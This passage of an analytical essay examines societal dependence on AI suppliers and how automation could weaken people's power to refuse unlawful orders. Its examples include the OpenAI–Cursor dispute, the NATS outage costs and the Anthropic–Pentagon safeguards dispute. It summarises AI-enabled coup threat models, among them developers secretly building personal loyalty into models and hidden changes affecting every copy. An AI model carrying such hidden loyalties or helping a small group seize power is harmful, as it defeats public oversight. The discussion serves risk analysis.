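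OpenAI acknowledged that the decision would affect developers most, though they had no part in the dispute. Developers had eleven weeks to prepare and could switch to other companies' models. They could also have continued using some OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

Grok Build, as Cursor was by then called, kept its access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI let the deadline pass without cutting it off, and on 2 December announced a new agreement with SpaceX that included stronger protections on how people could use the models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI did not explain why it had changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling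 shares to the public, and that SpaceX wanted to protect a product it had bought for $60 billion. Developers were like passengers in a transport strike settled at the last minute, dependent on an agreement between two other parties.

### What it costs to be prepared

Fuel depots can hold stocks, but stored flight data soon goes out of date. NATS told the review that storing more than four hours' worth would not help much, because after about two hours staff could no longer keep up with the changes by hand. For AI, the nearest thing to a stock is a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy that the developer cannot switch off. But the user has to pay for the computers and the staff to run them, and the copy will fall behind newer models.

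People can also take over from the computer. NATS estimated the cost of having enough staff to type in 80 per cent of the usual flight plans during the busiest seven months of the year, and the cost of having specialist engineers on site at all times. The table's last column compares these costs with the £75 million to £100 million lost in 2023.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Worth the money if it prevents one such loss every |
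|---|---|---|
| About 200 extra staff to type in plans | £10.75 million | 7 to 9 years |
| About 100 extra staff to keep specialists on site | £11.5 million to £16.9 million | 4 to 9 years |

The extra typists could not have prevented the whole loss. Even if they had, they might have been only just worth paying for, because the previous major failure at NATS was nearly nine years earlier, in December 2014. They would also get little practice, and NATS warned that so much typing would lead to dangerous errors. The specialists would have started sooner, but they might still have needed the manufacturer's help.

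The review accepted that neither precaution was justified in full. It recommended having specialists on site when air traffic is heaviest, and examining how to keep as many flights as possible going during a failure. The small team that typed in plans on 28 August could not keep the airlines running, but it helped controllers look after the aircraft already in the air. A small reserve of staff who can do the work by hand may therefore be enough to protect lives, even if running the whole service that way would cost far too much.

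Another precaution is to have a second supplier. Because of the Fable 5 order, the law firm Steptoe advised firms in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* not to let critical work depend on a single model. If two suppliers are each unavailable 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their failures are unrelated, a customer who can use either will have no service for less than an hour a year. But if half of each supplier's downtime has a cause that affects both, the customer will have no service for about 44 hours a year.

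NATS had two systems in separate rooms with separate power supplies, but both ran the same software. It uses different software in the backups for its most critical equipment, such as radar, but said this would cost too much to develop and test for flight plans. Customers of AI companies can have a similar problem if all their suppliers are in one country. While the US government was restricting Fable 5, it also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A European hospital with contracts with both Anthropic and OpenAI would have been less protected than it thought.

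A state could build its own AI system. In 2025 two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus and published its weights. It was less capable than the best commercial models, and keeping up with those would require a country to spend heavily on computers and specialists every year. Public ownership protects users from a supplier's commercial disputes, but it lets the government switch the system off. It also does not ensure that the owner understands the system. The British state owns almost half of NATS, but the repair still depended on a private manufacturer.

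A second supplier is probably enough protection for most offices. A hospital or power grid also needs either a supplier outside the first one's legal reach or a copy of the system that it can run itself. It also needs people who have practised working without either.

### Whether AI developers' staff can refuse

The people who build AI systems are few and hard to replace, which seems to give them the kind of power that skilled strikers have, although a company's existing models would keep working without its researchers until something broke. If the researchers walked out, the public might not notice for weeks, but investors would notice much sooner because the company's rivals would get ahead.

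In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how strong a threat to quit can be. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board members left. Many employees also had a financial reason to support him, because they expected to sell shares in the company.

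Employees have had less success in changing how their industry uses AI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, in which the company helped the US military analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but other companies took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

AI staff can put strong pressure on their employer if nearly all of them agree and have other jobs to go to. They have much less power over what the industry does, because another company can take a contract that their employer turns down. AI companies are also trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, they will depend less on the people who now have this leverage.

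The public might welcome that, since nobody elected these employees. OpenAI's staff, for example, overruled a board whose formal duty was to humanity, not to investors. But employees may also be the first to know that a system is dangerous or that their employer is misusing it, and they are harder to ignore if they can refuse to continue as well as complain.

### Orders that need nobody's cooperation

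On 13 March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared the right-wing politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The elected government fled and called a general strike. Workers shut down transport and power, many civil servants refused to obey Kapp, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days. Weber had expected officials to keep working for whoever took power, but in Berlin enough of them did not.

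Refusal does not always work. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and found other commanders, whose soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more. Replacing most of an army is much harder for a ruler than replacing one general.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take away this check on power without anyone planning it. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

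1. Companies depend on workers and customers, and states depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers.
2. Because these people can refuse, leave or rebel, institutions have to give them some of what they want.
3. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more kinds of work, competition pushes even reluctant companies and states to use it.
4. Institutions then lose less when people refuse to cooperate, so they have less reason to serve them.
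5. People who have lost income and influence find it harder to change the rules in their favour.

People can lose the power to refuse even if the AI systems never disobey anyone. A government whose software collects its revenue and runs its offices may be able to ignore a general strike.

Countries with a lot of oil offer a partial test, because their governments can raise money without most people's work. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil has helped autocrats stay in power. Norway remained democratic after discovering large oil reserves in 1969, but it already had a strong parliament, courts and trade unions. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a state needs its people less, if they are already in place. The test is only partial because even oil states need human soldiers and officials.

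In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three dangers of a faster route, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. The head of a state or company could have systems built to obey him personally. Developers could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that a government or army later uses. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover or attack computer networks.

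Automation can make unlawful orders harder to stop long before it replaces everyone who could refuse them. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 20 people, each of whom has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the order has a 12 per cent chance of going through. If AI takes over most of the work and only three people have to cooperate, that chance rises to 73 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real leaders choose loyal subordinates and one refusal may encourage others.

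No government is close to running an army without people. The argument depends on AI becoming able to do far more of the work people do, and nobody knows how quickly that will happen. But citizens who wait to find out may have the least power to object by the time the change is complete.

### What could take the place of refusal

Votes are the most obvious protection, because people keep them even when their work is no longer needed. Pensioners no longer work, yet politicians in many democracies are careful not to cut their pensions. But a vote protects people only if officials count it honestly and the losers give up power. A president who refuses to leave office needs police and soldiers, who can refuse to keep him there. If machines could do that job, votes would protect people less.

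The law can keep people involved where their refusal matters most. A parliament could require several officials from different bodies to approve any use of force within the country, even if a computer could carry it out alone. This would slow emergency responses, and a government determined to break the law could ignore the requirement. But the requirement would at least make the unlawful step visible to courts and anyone else whose cooperation the government still needed.

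People who own part of the companies that profit from AI could have an income without working. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. People living on income from ownership would therefore still depend on politics to protect it.

Competition between AI suppliers helps a customer whose supplier withdraws. It also makes a supplier's refusal to do something harmful less effective, as happened when Google left Project Maven. Some people therefore want AI systems themselves to refuse unlawful orders, whichever company makes them. A system that refused to help rig an election could do part of what civil servants did when they refused to work for Kapp.

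The main objection is that somebody has to decide what the system will refuse, and at present its maker usually does. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense made this a practical question in early 2026. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the department but would not let it use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*, the department said it would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use".

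Anthropic did not give way, and in March the department declared the company a supply chain risk. CTV News' *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row* reported that this was the first time the government had publicly given an American company that label. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had written that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), replied that the department's letter applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, and said Anthropic would challenge the decision in court.

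According to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk.’* (2026), the administration argued that a company with such exceptions was making military policy in place of the government and the American people. This is a serious point because nobody elected Anthropic, and another company might choose its exceptions for worse reasons. But "any lawful use" is a weak safeguard if the government also decides what is lawful and does much of its work in secret. The supplier may then be one of the few outsiders able to object.

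Refusing an unlawful order is easier to justify than refusing a lawful one that the AI's supplier dislikes. The law already requires soldiers to disobey clearly unlawful orders. A legislature could publicly set similar limits for AI, so that companies would not have to invent their own. AI systems would still make mistakes, since an order to delete voter records may be fraud or routine maintenance. Anyone who controls a model's weights can also often train it to stop refusing.

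A thousand copies of one AI model may all obey an order that some soldiers in a group of a thousand might refuse. A single hidden change by the developer could also affect every copy. Governments could reduce this danger by using systems from several developers, letting outside specialists test them for hidden loyalties, and keeping enough people in the police, the army and the civil service for their refusal to matter.
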